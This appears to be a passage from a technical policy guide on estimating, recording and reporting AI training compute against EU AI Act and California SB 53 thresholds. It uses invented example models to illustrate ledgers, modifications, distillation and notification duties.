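Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that the regulator compare the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product) with the threshold. For estimates of *a* and 1.4*a*, the geometric mean is about 1.18*a*. They say that using it reduces the difference from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.18, and they describe the result as more robust. An annex to the study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which gives 1.17*a*.

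The reduction follows from the definition of the geometric mean, which lies halfway between the two estimates in terms of ratios and so is always closer to each of them than they are to each other. This holds even if both estimates are badly wrong. For example, if both calculations leave out the same training stage, their mean leaves it out too.

Averaging the two estimates reduces the typical error by about 30 per cent when their errors are independent and similar in size, because the errors partly cancel. But the errors are not independent when the utilisation figure comes from a count of operations, and if one estimate contains a plain mistake, averaging removes only half of it. For DeepSeek-V3, the geometric mean of 3.3 × 10^24 and the mistaken 7.9 × 10^24 is 5.1 × 10^24, more than a third above the 3.7 × 10^24 that the company's measurements support. Finding the right peak speed would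 have reduced the error more than averaging did.

Near a threshold, the mean can also hide the disagreement. Estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.15 × 10^25 have a geometric mean of 9.9 × 10^24, just below the EU figure, although one method puts the model 15% above it. Reporting both estimates is still a good idea, since a large gap gives the developer reason to look for a missing stage or a wrong assumption.

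Erben and colleagues based the study's 20 per cent exemption for minor operations on the same calculation. They rounded up the 18 per cent gap that remained after averaging and argued that anything smaller is within the noise. But omitting work always lowers the total, whereas measurement error can raise or lower it. If a developer's estimate is already too low by a factor of 1.18 and the developer also omits a fifth of the work, the records will show about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used 1.4 × 10^25.

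In the invented ledger, Model A's compute outside pre-training is 17 per cent of its total, so the exemption could cover all of it. The planned February run would raise that share to 26 per cent, and the developer would then need details it had no duty to collect. Erben and colleagues defend the rule because thresholds work on the scale of tenfold differences. That is reasonable for a regulator identifying the most advanced models, but not for a company deciding whether it must notify the Commission.

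### Long texts and mixtures of experts

The formula 6PD leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention because they do not involve parameters. These comparisons are a small part of the compute on short texts, but the number per token grows with the length of the text.

The size of the omission depends on the model's width, *w*, the number of values it uses to represent each token. A conventional model has about 12*w*² parameters in each layer, so a forward pass takes about 24*w*² operations per token per layer. For a text of *s* tokens, attention's necessary comparisons add about 2*sw* operations, or a fraction *s* ÷ (12*w*) of that figure. At a width of 16,000, which is plausible for a model with 400 billion parameters, attention adds about 4 per cent on texts of 8,000 tokens and about two-thirds on texts of 131,000.

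Erben and colleagues tested the shortcut on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which did about 5 per cent of its training on texts of 131,000 tokens and most of the rest on texts of about 8,000. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of 6 or 7 per cent. The rough rule above predicts about 7 per cent for that mix. Both figures are architecture-based, so the result supports the shortcut for a model of this kind but does not test one method against the other. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula if developers start training mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

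A footnote in the Commission's guidelines gives a condition for using the shortcut safely, but it seems to contain a mistake. The condition is that the number of *parameters* must be well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. A model with a billion parameters would meet it for any text much shorter than 12 billion tokens, so in practice the condition excludes nothing. The arithmetic supports using the model's *width* instead of its parameter count. This is far stricter, and developers that train on long texts should use it.

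The gap is wider for mixture-of-experts models, because leaving most experts inactive reduces the work that 6PD counts but not the comparisons in attention. In figures from Zhao and colleagues for texts of 4,096 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 needs 250 billion operations per token, 13 per cent more than six times its number of active parameters. The excess is less than 1 per cent for the 405-billion-parameter Llama, which uses every parameter for every token.

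Using the wrong parameter count is a much bigger mistake. The Commission's guidelines define P as the *total* number of parameters, which is correct for the dense models they apply the formula to, because those use every parameter for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, P has to be the number of active parameters, as Erben and colleagues recommend. Using the total instead gives the estimate in the last row of the DeepSeek table, which is 18 times too high.

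### Precision, recomputation and shared chips

The Commission counts every operation equally, whether the numbers have 8, 16 or 32 bits. Precision affects only the hardware-based estimate, through the peak speed. A single run often mixes formats. In training DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek kept attention and several other components at higher precision, so no one peak speed describes all the work. The practical answer is to record the peak speed the engineers used to calculate utilisation and use it in the formula.

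Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with additions. This would break the equal-counting rule, because they get 0.16 by dividing 6 by the saving in energy, which is about 38-fold. An addition that uses little energy still counts as an operation, so removing every multiplication would only halve the count. With a factor of 0.16, the ledger would record a model at 10^25 FLOP as about 2.7 × 10^23.

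Recomputing activations does not count towards the EU total, but a hardware-based estimate may include it. If a developer recomputes all of them, the chips do an extra forward pass, which raises the operations per parameter per token from 6 to 8. Utilisation measured by counters on the chips would include all 8 and overstate the training compute by a third. Utilisation calculated from the model's design leaves out the extra work. Only estimates that use the counters therefore fit Erben and colleagues' description of hardware-based estimates as typically capturing all computation and so providing a natural ceiling.

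Shared chips cause a different problem, because Erben and colleagues report that developers cannot currently measure utilisation separately for each program running on a chip. If a chip trains one model in 16-bit while another model answers questions on it in 8-bit, the log mixes the two. They suggest using the peak speed of the smallest number format, which tends to overestimate compute. Running each job on separate chips or at separate times is simpler, and it also keeps evaluations, which do not count in the EU, out of the training figure.

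Chips failed about every three hours during the training of Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduced utilisation by only about 1 per cent. Returning to an earlier saved version of the model is a bigger concern, because the repeated work adds to the chip-hours but not to the planned number of tokens. DeepSeek reported no such returns for V3.

### Reinforcement learning

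The formula 6PD assumes that a model trains on every token it processes. In reinforcement learning, the software may use only some of the model's attempts to update the parameters, so generating attempts and updating parameters need separate counts:

C ≈ 2P × (tokens in generation) + 6P × (tokens in updates)

*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) and *Divergent Paths* (2026) both use this formula for each step of training. The experiment in *Divergent Paths* trained a model with 8.2 billion parameters using GRPO, a popular method in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and learns from their relative scores. If all the attempts in a group earn the same score, the model can learn nothing from them, and the software drops the group before the update. Generation, which included reading prompts as well as writing answers, took 89 per cent of the compute, and updates took 11 per cent. Since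 the formula counts 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token in generation and 6 for each token in updates, the updates processed only about 4 per cent as many tokens as generation did.

Other papers use a single multiplier for every generated token. *BREAD* (2025) uses 6, which covers one forward and one backward pass but omits the separate pass that generated the text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses 10: 2 for generation, 6 for the update, and 2 for a reference model, another model that also processes each attempt. Without a reference model, the multiplier is 8. The multipliers of 8 and 10 are right if the model trains on every attempt, but far too high if training skips many of them.

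The outcome for Model A depends on this choice. Its ledger lists 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for generating attempts and 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP for updating parameters, and the rest of its cumulative total is 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

| How the developer counts reinforcement learning | Entry (FLOP) | Model A's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 2.0 × 10^23 | 8.9 × 10^24 |
| 2 per token in generation, 6 per token in updates | 7.0 × 10^23 | 9.4 × 10^24 |
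| 6 per token in generation | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| 8 per token in generation | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1.07 × 10^25 |
| 10 per token in generation | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.12 × 10^25 |

A developer could reach the first row by accident. *Planner-R1* (2025) explains that VERL, a software package for reinforcement learning, reports utilisation only for the parameter updates, not for generation or the reference model. The paper leaves both out of its own total. In a run like the one in *Divergent Paths*, a ledger that relied on such figures would miss almost nine-tenths of the compute.

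Models that score the attempts add to the training compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* accounts for this by adding the reward model's size to the main model's when calculating the compute used for generation. If the two models are the same size, that compute doubles.

Estimating compute from chip-hours is also difficult in reinforcement learning, because time is not proportional to operations. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed the stages for a model with 32 billion parameters. Generation took 49 per cent of the time on ordinary tasks and 58 per cent when they lengthened the answers to imitate extended reasoning. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes a method in which a typical step lasted 413 seconds. Generating and judging answers took about 94 per cent of that time, and updating the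 parameters took about 10 seconds.

A chip usually runs well below its peak speed when it generates text, because it spends much of its time fetching parameters and stored results from memory. Applying the utilisation from pre-training to all the hours would therefore overstate the compute. Suppose a job spends half its time generating at 10 per cent utilisation and half updating at 40 per cent. The average is 25 per cent, so a developer that assumed 40 per cent throughout would overstate the compute by 60 per cent. Counting tokens avoids the problem if the software logs generation and update tokens separately.

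These measurements come from research experiments, some on models far smaller than those trained with about 10^25 FLOP, and the split between generation and updates varies with the task and the method. This is good evidence that a developer has to measure its own split and can't reliably infer it from these results.

### The 30 per cent margin

The Commission allows any method as long as the result is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate. It allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training ends. Developers should document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

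The 30 per cent margin applies to the accuracy of the estimate and does not raise the threshold from 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If a developer reports 9.4 × 10^24, as for Model A, the true figure could be as high as 1.22 × 10^25 and the estimate would still be acceptable. A developer can be sure that a model is below the threshold only if the estimate is under about 7.7 × 10^24, and sure that it is above only if the estimate exceeds about 1.43 × 10^25. The guidelines do not specify how to treat estimates between these two values, so a cautious developer would prepare to notify or reduce the uncertainty.

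The average gap in the 23-model comparison is about as large as the margin. Suppose two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 and one is exactly right. If a developer reports the higher estimate and the lower is right, the error is 29 per cent of the reported figure, just inside the margin. If it reports the lower and the higher is right, the error is 40 per cent, which is outside the margin. A developer that does not know why its estimates differ is therefore safer reporting the higher one.

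Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about a model's design. But a ledger under the Commission's rules has to separate work that counts from work that doesn't, and chip-hours alone do not do this. Chip-hours work well for a long pre-training run on dedicated chips, while token counts are better for synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

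Documenting the assumptions need not take long. An entry for the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 could give 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, calculated from 2.664 million H800 hours at 38.94 per cent of the 16-bit peak. It would also record that the utilisation figure is based on 250 billion operations per token and counts half of the attention computation. Finally, it would include the 6PD estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is lower mainly because it leaves out attention.

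## Recording compute across a family of related models

After training a model, a developer usually updates it, makes specialised versions or uses it to train smaller models, and other companies may build on it too. An estimate for a single run, like the one for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, is therefore one entry in a larger record. That record also has to show which earlier work each model builds on, because the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to cumulative compute.

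### The ledger as a graph

A practical structure is a graph, in the mathematical sense of points joined by links. Each version of a model is a point, or node, and so is each job that generates training data. A node carries only the compute spent on that version or job. Each link shows what a later node inherited from an earlier one:

- **Weights.** The later model starts from the earlier model's parameters or merges them with others. All the compute that went into those parameters carries over.
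- **Data.** The model trains on a dataset that a generation job produced. The job's compute carries over if the dataset is private.
- **Outputs.** A generation job ran an earlier model to produce its data. The cost of running that model is already in the job's own figure, and the compute that trained it does not carry over.

The cumulative total for a model M is then

T(M) = Σ c(n), for every n in A(M)

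Here c(n) is the compute of node n alone. A(M) contains M, every model its weights descend from, and every private data job that any of those models trained on. A(M) is a set, so each node appears once, however many paths lead to it. In a spreadsheet of running totals, if a developer merges two versions of a model and adds their totals, the ancestor's compute counts twice because each total already includes it.

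No law prescribes the fields of an entry, but the rules covered so far, and those on modified models below, suggest the following.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Identity | Model or data job, version, dates, and whether the work is planned, running or finished |
| Activity | Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, data generation, merging |
| Own compute | FLOP for this node alone, with parameter updates separate from the rest |
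| Method | Formula, inputs, and the location of the logs |
| Uncertainty | A low and a high estimate |
| Inheritance | Each earlier node, the exact saved version, and the type of link |
| Who did the work | The developer, a contractor, a customer or an unrelated company |
| Data status | Public or private, used or discarded |
| Legal treatment | Counted or excluded under each law, with the reason and the version of the rule |
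| Release | Date the model first went on the EU market |

The release date matters because developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies that deadline to the model's whole lifecycle, so updating an older model in 2026 does not appear to bring the deadline forward.

### An invented lineage

The next table shows an invented model family called Larch. Larch-Base has 100 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. The formula 6PD gives 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating private synthetic data took another 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Larch-Base was then turned into the released model, Larch-1, by reinforcement learning that took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The table gives compute in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10.

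| Node | Own compute | Inherits | Cumulative total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data job 1 | 0.8 | Outputs of an older model | – |
| Larch-Base | 7.2 | Data from job 1 | 8.0 |
| Larch-1 | 1.2 | Weights of Larch-Base | 9.2 |
| Larch-1.1 | 1.2 | Weights of Larch-1 | 10.4 |
| Larch-Code | 0.3 | Weights of Larch-1 | 9.5 |
| Larch-Law | 0.4 | Weights of Larch-1 | 9.6 |
| Larch-Duo | Negligible | Weights of Larch-Code and Larch-Law | 9.9 |
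| Data job 2 | 1.0 | Outputs of Larch-1 | – |
| Larch-Mini | 0.3 | Data from job 2 | 1.3 |

Larch-1 has a total of 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 8 per cent below the threshold. Some months after its release, the developer trains it on 2 trillion tokens of newer text, which adds 6 × 100 billion × 2 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The updated model, Larch-1.1, has a total of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP and is over the threshold, although the update used only a sixth as much compute as the original pre-training.

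### The developer's own updates

Under the guidelines' lifecycle rule, everything the developer does after the large pre-training run starts belongs to the same model, so the developer cannot treat Larch-1.1 as a new model that took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to make. The European Commission extends the rule to work done by others on the developer's behalf. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes later development by the original provider (the AI Act's term for the company that puts a model on the market under its own name and has the legal duties for it) as "never a new model". The Commission chose this broad definition because techniques such as merging, distillation and quantisation (storing a model's parameters in fewer bits) make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

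The argument would not help the developer anyway. Under Annex A.1 of the guidelines, a model's total includes the compute behind any weights it starts from, so Larch-1.1 would also have a total of 1.04 × 10^25 if it were treated as a new model. To reset the count, the developer would have to start again from untrained parameters.

If Larch-1 stays on sale after the update, a literal reading of the same-model rule makes it an earlier stage of a model that is now over the threshold. The guidelines do not explain whether the duties for models with systemic risk would then also cover Larch-1. The developer needs the version history to answer that question if the Commission asks.

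Branches are harder to classify. Larch-Code and Larch-Law are separate specialised versions of Larch-1, and neither benefits from the other's fine-tuning. Adding only each version's own fine-tuning to Larch-1's compute gives 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for Larch-Code and 9.6 × 10^24 for Larch-Law. However, if all of the developer's later work counts as part of one model, the developer might have to add both branches to Larch-1, for a total of 9.9 × 10^24. A third branch of 0.2 × 10^24 would then take the family over the threshold, even if no single version had more than 9.6 × 10^24. Counting each version separately seems more sensible, because the Commission's general rule counts compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines do not settle the point, but a ledger that stores each node separately can produce both figures.

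### When another company modifies the model

Different rules apply when an unrelated company modifies the model. Under Section 3.2 of the European Commission's guidelines, that company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as an indicator of such a change, so the company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model.

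For a model without systemic risk, that means a third of the compute that directly updated the parameters. This excludes the compute used to generate Larch-1's synthetic data and leaves 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or somewhat less if generating attempts in reinforcement learning doesn't count as a direct contribution. A third of 8.4 × 10^24 is 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train the whole model on about 4.7 trillion tokens. The next table applies the rule to four modifications of Larch-1 by outside companies.

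| Modification | FLOP | Threshold that applies | Does the company become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion tokens, original compute known | 1.2 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^24 | No |
| 200 billion tokens, original compute unknown | 1.2 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes |
| 2 trillion tokens, original compute known | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^24 | No |
| 5 trillion tokens, original compute known | 3.0 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^24 | Yes |

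The third row is the same update that produced Larch-1.1. If the original developer makes it, the model passes 10^25 FLOP and is presumed to pose systemic risk. If an unrelated company makes it, the resulting model has the same total compute, but the company does not become a provider because the update used only 14 per cent of the original model's compute. The original developer did not make the update either, so the presumption may apply to nobody. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could treat a smaller modification as significant, but a company planning such an update would not expect it to.

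In the last row, the company does become a provider. Since the annex counts inherited weights, its model appears to have a cumulative total of 1.22 × 10^25 FLOP and to be over the threshold for systemic risk. The guidelines directly address only the case where the original model was already in the systemic-risk class. The ledger needs two totals because a company in this position that used a third of Larch-1's *cumulative* compute (3.07 × 10^24 FLOP) as its threshold would wrongly conclude that it had no duties.

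The second row shows the fallback for a company that does not know the original model's compute, cannot be expected to know it, and cannot estimate it. The threshold is then a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model. For Larch-1, the fallback is 84 times lower than the true figure, and full fine-tuning on about 56 billion tokens would cross it.

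Not knowing the original model's compute rarely helps the modifier, because a model normally has at least as much compute as the fallback assumes for its class. The exception is a model that the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk despite its using well below 10^25 FLOP. If such a model used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the one-third threshold would be 10^24, but a modifier that could not find out the model's compute could use up to 3.3 × 10^24.

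A developer can spare its customers this problem by publishing its training-compute figure. The European Commission's FAQ lists a model's parameters, but not its compute, among the information that developers must give to companies that build on the model. A customer that also knows the number of training tokens can estimate the compute itself with 6PD.

A modifier who becomes a provider has duties that depend on the original model. If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the duties apply only to the modification and include documenting the changes and summarising the new training data. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to be one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the systemic risks. For Larch-1.1, a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of the cumulative total, or 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

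A relative threshold makes sense because training on a given amount of text takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed number of FLOP would treat modifiers of large models more harshly. The one-third figure is less well supported. The European Commission says it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, but it cites no measurements. It also acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

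The guidelines do not specify whether to add together a company's successive modifications. If a company adds a fifth of the original compute in January and another fifth in June, neither modification exceeds a third, but together they do. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service without holding the weights, the Commission would decide case by case who had modified the model, and it says that control over the weights may be an important factor. If it treated the developer as the modifier, the customer's compute would count toward the developer's total, so developers should log these jobs too.

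### California's wording

California's SB 53 has no equivalent of the one-third rule. Its compute total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". For a developer's own updates, this works much like the EU rule, apart from the uncertainty over synthetic data.

The wording could be stricter than the EU's for an outside company, because "the developer" may be someone other than the developer of the preceding model. On that reading, a company that took an open model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and added 2 × 10^24 would have a frontier model, although it contributed only 2 per cent of the total. The company could instead argue that the original run counts only towards the original developer's total. The wording also sets no clear minimum for fine-tuning, since "material" may apply only to the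 "other" modifications. The revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but a large company that fine-tunes other developers' models should get legal advice.

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, did set a separate threshold for modifications. It covered a fine-tuned version of an already covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That was 30 per cent of the main threshold, close to the Commission's third. But Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the bill did not appear to count fine-tuning when the starting model was below 10^26 operations. A developer could have stopped just short of the threshold and called the rest of the training fine-tuning. SB 53 closes that gap by including later training in the total.

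### Merged and combined models

Merging combines the parameters of several models into one new set, for example by averaging them. The European Commission counts the compute used to train all the combined weights. Erben and colleagues add that a shared ancestor should count once, which is also the graph's rule. For Larch-Duo, adding the totals of Larch-Code and Larch-Law would count Larch-1 twice and give 1.91 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the threshold. The correct total under this rule is Larch-1 plus the two fine-tuning runs, or 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

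Checkpoint averaging is a simpler case. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and developers sometimes average several from the same run to get a model that performs better on unfamiliar inputs. Each checkpoint's compute includes all the compute of the one before it, plus a little more. When this shared compute is counted only once, the total is the compute of the run, and the averaging adds almost nothing. Ten checkpoints from a run of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP therefore still count as 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

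Even without double counting, the total for a merged model can overstate its capabilities, because combining two independently trained models does not make the result twice as capable. Erben and colleagues worry that counting all the compute could discourage merging, a useful technique that some leading companies use routinely, but they still recommend adding the unique compute of each model.

For a mixture-of-experts model built from existing models, Erben and colleagues recommend using the compute of the largest constituent instead of the sum. If a developer combines ten models as experts, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the total is recorded as 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. They argue that the combined model mostly draws on capabilities its parts already had, much like a system that sends each question to whichever of several separate models is likely to answer it best. They would not add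 up compute for such a system either, because it changes no parameters.

The maximum rule is hard to reconcile with their rule for merging. If the developer averaged the same ten models into one set of parameters, and they had no common ancestor, the total would be 10^26 FLOP. Combining them in a mixture-of-experts model keeps more of what each one learned, yet it would count for a tenth as much. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can also leave compute uncounted. One model of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and nine of 9.5 × 10^24 would count as 9.9 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold, although the sum is 9.5 × 10^25. They had seen no evidence of developers doing this and preferred the maximum because it is practical, but they would reconsider if it became common.

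The Commission's annex counts the compute for all inherited weights instead of applying the maximum rule. This gives 10^26 FLOP for the ten models if they are unrelated. Often they will be related, and a graph then gives an intermediate total. If the ten models share a base of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and each adds 2 × 10^24 of its own, the total is 8 × 10^24 plus 2 × 10^25, or 2.8 × 10^25. If the developer creates the experts by copying a single model ten times, the total is that model's 10^25. In every case, any training after the combination is added to the total.

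### Distillation

A distilled model does not inherit its teacher's training compute, because it is trained on the teacher's outputs and does not reuse its weights. Larch-Mini, for example, has 10 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 5 trillion tokens generated by Larch-1. Generating those tokens took 2 × 100 billion × 5 trillion = 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on them took 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Larch-Mini's total is therefore 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which includes none of Larch-1's 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

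The total would be much higher if the developer had made the small model by pruning, which removes parameters from a larger model and keeps the rest. A pruned copy of Larch-1 with 10 billion parameters, trained on the same 5 trillion tokens, would inherit weights from Larch-1, so its total would be 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. This would be eight times Larch-Mini's total and over the threshold, even if the two models performed equally well. A ledger that describes both models only as "derived from Larch-1" would not contain enough information to apply the rule.

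The European Commission might, however, regard Larch-Mini as part of Larch-1's lifecycle, because it lists distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary of a model. The annex excludes the compute used to train a parent "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which suggests that Larch-Mini's total stays low. But the phrase is unclear, since a model's own training normally counts towards its total. It is safer to record the link to the teacher even when it adds no compute to the total.

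### Loopholes and proposed remedies

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four ways to get more capability without a matching increase in counted compute. They wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, when President Biden's executive order was still in force. Their American recommendations are now mostly of historical interest, but the European ones still apply to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The table compares them with the Commission's later position.

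| Technique | Claimed effect | Proposed remedy | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive fine-tuning | Detectable general improvement from about 15% more compute | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute | Count all of the developer's own fine-tuning |
| Model reuse | Up to 10 times less compute | Lower the EU threshold to 10^24, or regulate the student whenever the teacher is over the threshold | Count running the teacher to make private data, but not training it |
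| Model expansion | 20 to 76% less compute | Lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^24 | Count inherited weights, with no change to the threshold |
| More compute per answer | Up to about 100 times less training compute for general tasks | Convert the extra compute into training compute | Not counted |

The 15 per cent figure for fine-tuning is roughly the extra compute needed for a statistically convincing improvement. In data from a DeepMind scaling study, a model's average prediction error varied by about 1 per cent from chance alone, so the improvement has to be about 2 per cent. Error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15, so cutting it by 2 per cent takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times as much compute. Pistillo and Villalobos round this 14.4 per cent increase up to 15. They would ignore smaller amounts because fine-tuning is so common. At the end of 2024, one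 public repository, Hugging Face, held more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

This is a reasonable estimate of how much ordinary pre-training produces a noticeable change in average performance. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, which concentrates on selected tasks. The paper cites a method that greatly improved some results with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pre-training compute. For a developer's own ledger, the EU's approach of counting everything is simpler and avoids a dispute about which total to use as the baseline. The Larch-1.1 update is 17 per cent of the original pre-training but 13 per cent of Larch-1's total, so whether the update alone would exceed a 15 per cent threshold depends on which figure the rule used.

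Model reuse includes distillation and two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained model guides a new one that may surpass it. Reincarnation uses previously trained models to train another faster. In one experiment the paper cites, a kickstarted model matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth as many steps. Reincarnated models needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match an earlier model, and 2 to 5 times less to beat it.

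The evidence for a tenfold saving from distillation is weaker. Several of the examples compare the sizes of the student and teacher models rather than the compute needed for equal performance. The paper's own graph does compare compute at equal performance, and the best distilled models in it saved 60 per cent, a factor of 2.5. That would justify a threshold of 4 × 10^24, not 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

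The difference matters for Larch-Mini, whose 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP would be over the lower threshold. Larch-1, at 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, would still be under the ordinary threshold, so the small student would have duties that its larger and probably more capable teacher did not. The other remedy, regulating a student whenever its teacher is over the threshold, avoids this. Larch-Mini would be exempt if Larch-1 taught it and covered if Larch-1.1 did. A regulator could enforce that rule only if developers recorded which version was the teacher.

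It would also close the gap that Casper and colleagues' principles expose, where a developer keeps a large teacher for internal use and sells only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos, who call such a teacher "incognito", note that the tactic works only if regulators don't check for unreleased models. The guidelines may also close this gap, because the European Commission regards a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service it provides to others. It is unclear whether producing training data for a commercial model qualifies.

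Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a trained model, and the larger model then learns faster than one trained from scratch. The loophole this creates is partly closed in the EU, where compute spent before the expansion counts toward the total because the weights carry over. If a developer spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP on a small model and another 6 × 10^24 after expanding it, the total is 1.2 × 10^25. The expanded model may still perform as well as one that took more compute. Lowering the threshold for expanded models to compensate would treat expansion differently from a better training algorithm or cleaner data, which can also save compute, and would give developers a reason to describe their methods in whatever way qualified for the higher threshold.

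The fourth technique uses more compute per answer without changing training, for example by generating many attempts and selecting the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The effect extends further for mathematics and coding. Under their remedy, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run at 1,000 times the usual compute could count as a 10^26 model. They recognise that the technique makes every answer more expensive, which limits its appeal as a way to avoid regulation, and that the conversion rate varies by task. Compute per answer is also difficult to record in a ledger of training compute, because it can change from one request to the next while the model stays the same.

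### Identifying a new model by its behaviour

Under all of these rules, whether a modified model counts as new depends on compute or on which company used it. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes testing the modified model's behaviour. It describes two kinds of test and deliberately leaves the thresholds to policymakers. It belongs to the same Joint Research Centre collection as the study by Erben and colleagues, and neither represents the Commission's position.

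One test compares the capability profiles of two versions of a model. An evaluator scores each version in four broad areas, which are roughly finding relevant information, understanding and producing language, learning and using concepts, and quantitative and logical reasoning. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* also uses these areas to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The distance between the versions is the sum of the absolute differences in their scores. If an update raised Larch-1's scores by 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.6, the distance would be 0.9.

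Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to other measures of distance because it adds up over successive updates, as long as each score keeps moving in the same direction. If the limit were 1.0 and a second update had the same effect as the first, the model would be 1.8 away from the original and would count as new. An evaluator that compared each version only with its predecessor would get 0.9 both times and would not count either version as new. The ledger would therefore have to keep the original model's test results so that every later version could be compared with them.

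The other test compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions, using a measure called chance-adjusted probability agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would choose the same option. Suppose both versions answer 80 per cent of questions correctly and each question has four options. Unrelated models would both be right 64 per cent of the time and would choose the same wrong answer about 1.3 per cent of the time, so expected agreement is about 65.3 per cent. If the two versions actually agree on 90 per cent of questions, κ is about 0.71. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The full version of the measure uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, not just its final choice.

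The tests can give opposite results. A modified model may get different questions right while its overall scores stay the same, which lowers κ but leaves the profile unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because a general-purpose model handles a wide range of tasks, and comparing individual answers across them all would take a huge number of questions. But a profile can miss a narrow change. Fine-tuning might make a model much better at one dangerous task, or more willing to help with it, while barely affecting the four scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a model's tendencies to its profile but leave this to future work.

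Behavioural tests also require a finished model, so a developer can't use them before training to find out whether an update will create new duties. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore consider indicators that are easier to measure, including the amount of compute and data in a modification, and propose experiments to test how well these predict changes in behaviour. These experiments could provide the evidence the one-third rule lacks. Researchers would modify a set of models by different amounts, measure the distance each time, and see whether anything notable happens near a third. A developer that attached test results to every node of its ledger would already have some of the data.

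## Setting alerts on planned training runs

In the EU, a developer needs to forecast a model's compute before training starts, because the duty to notify the Commission can begin as soon as the developer knows the model will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A planned-compute alert gives staff that forecast while they can still change the plan.

### The duty to notify

The European Commission's *Article 52*, in the version consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires notification "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The period starts when the model meets the condition for systemic risk or when it becomes known that the model will meet it, whichever comes first. Two weeks is the maximum, and a developer with a finished estimate has little reason to wait that long.

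It is harder to determine when a developer "knows" that it will cross the threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the estimate made before the large pre-training run can be used to decide this. If the estimate is over the threshold, the developer should notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, it keeps monitoring.

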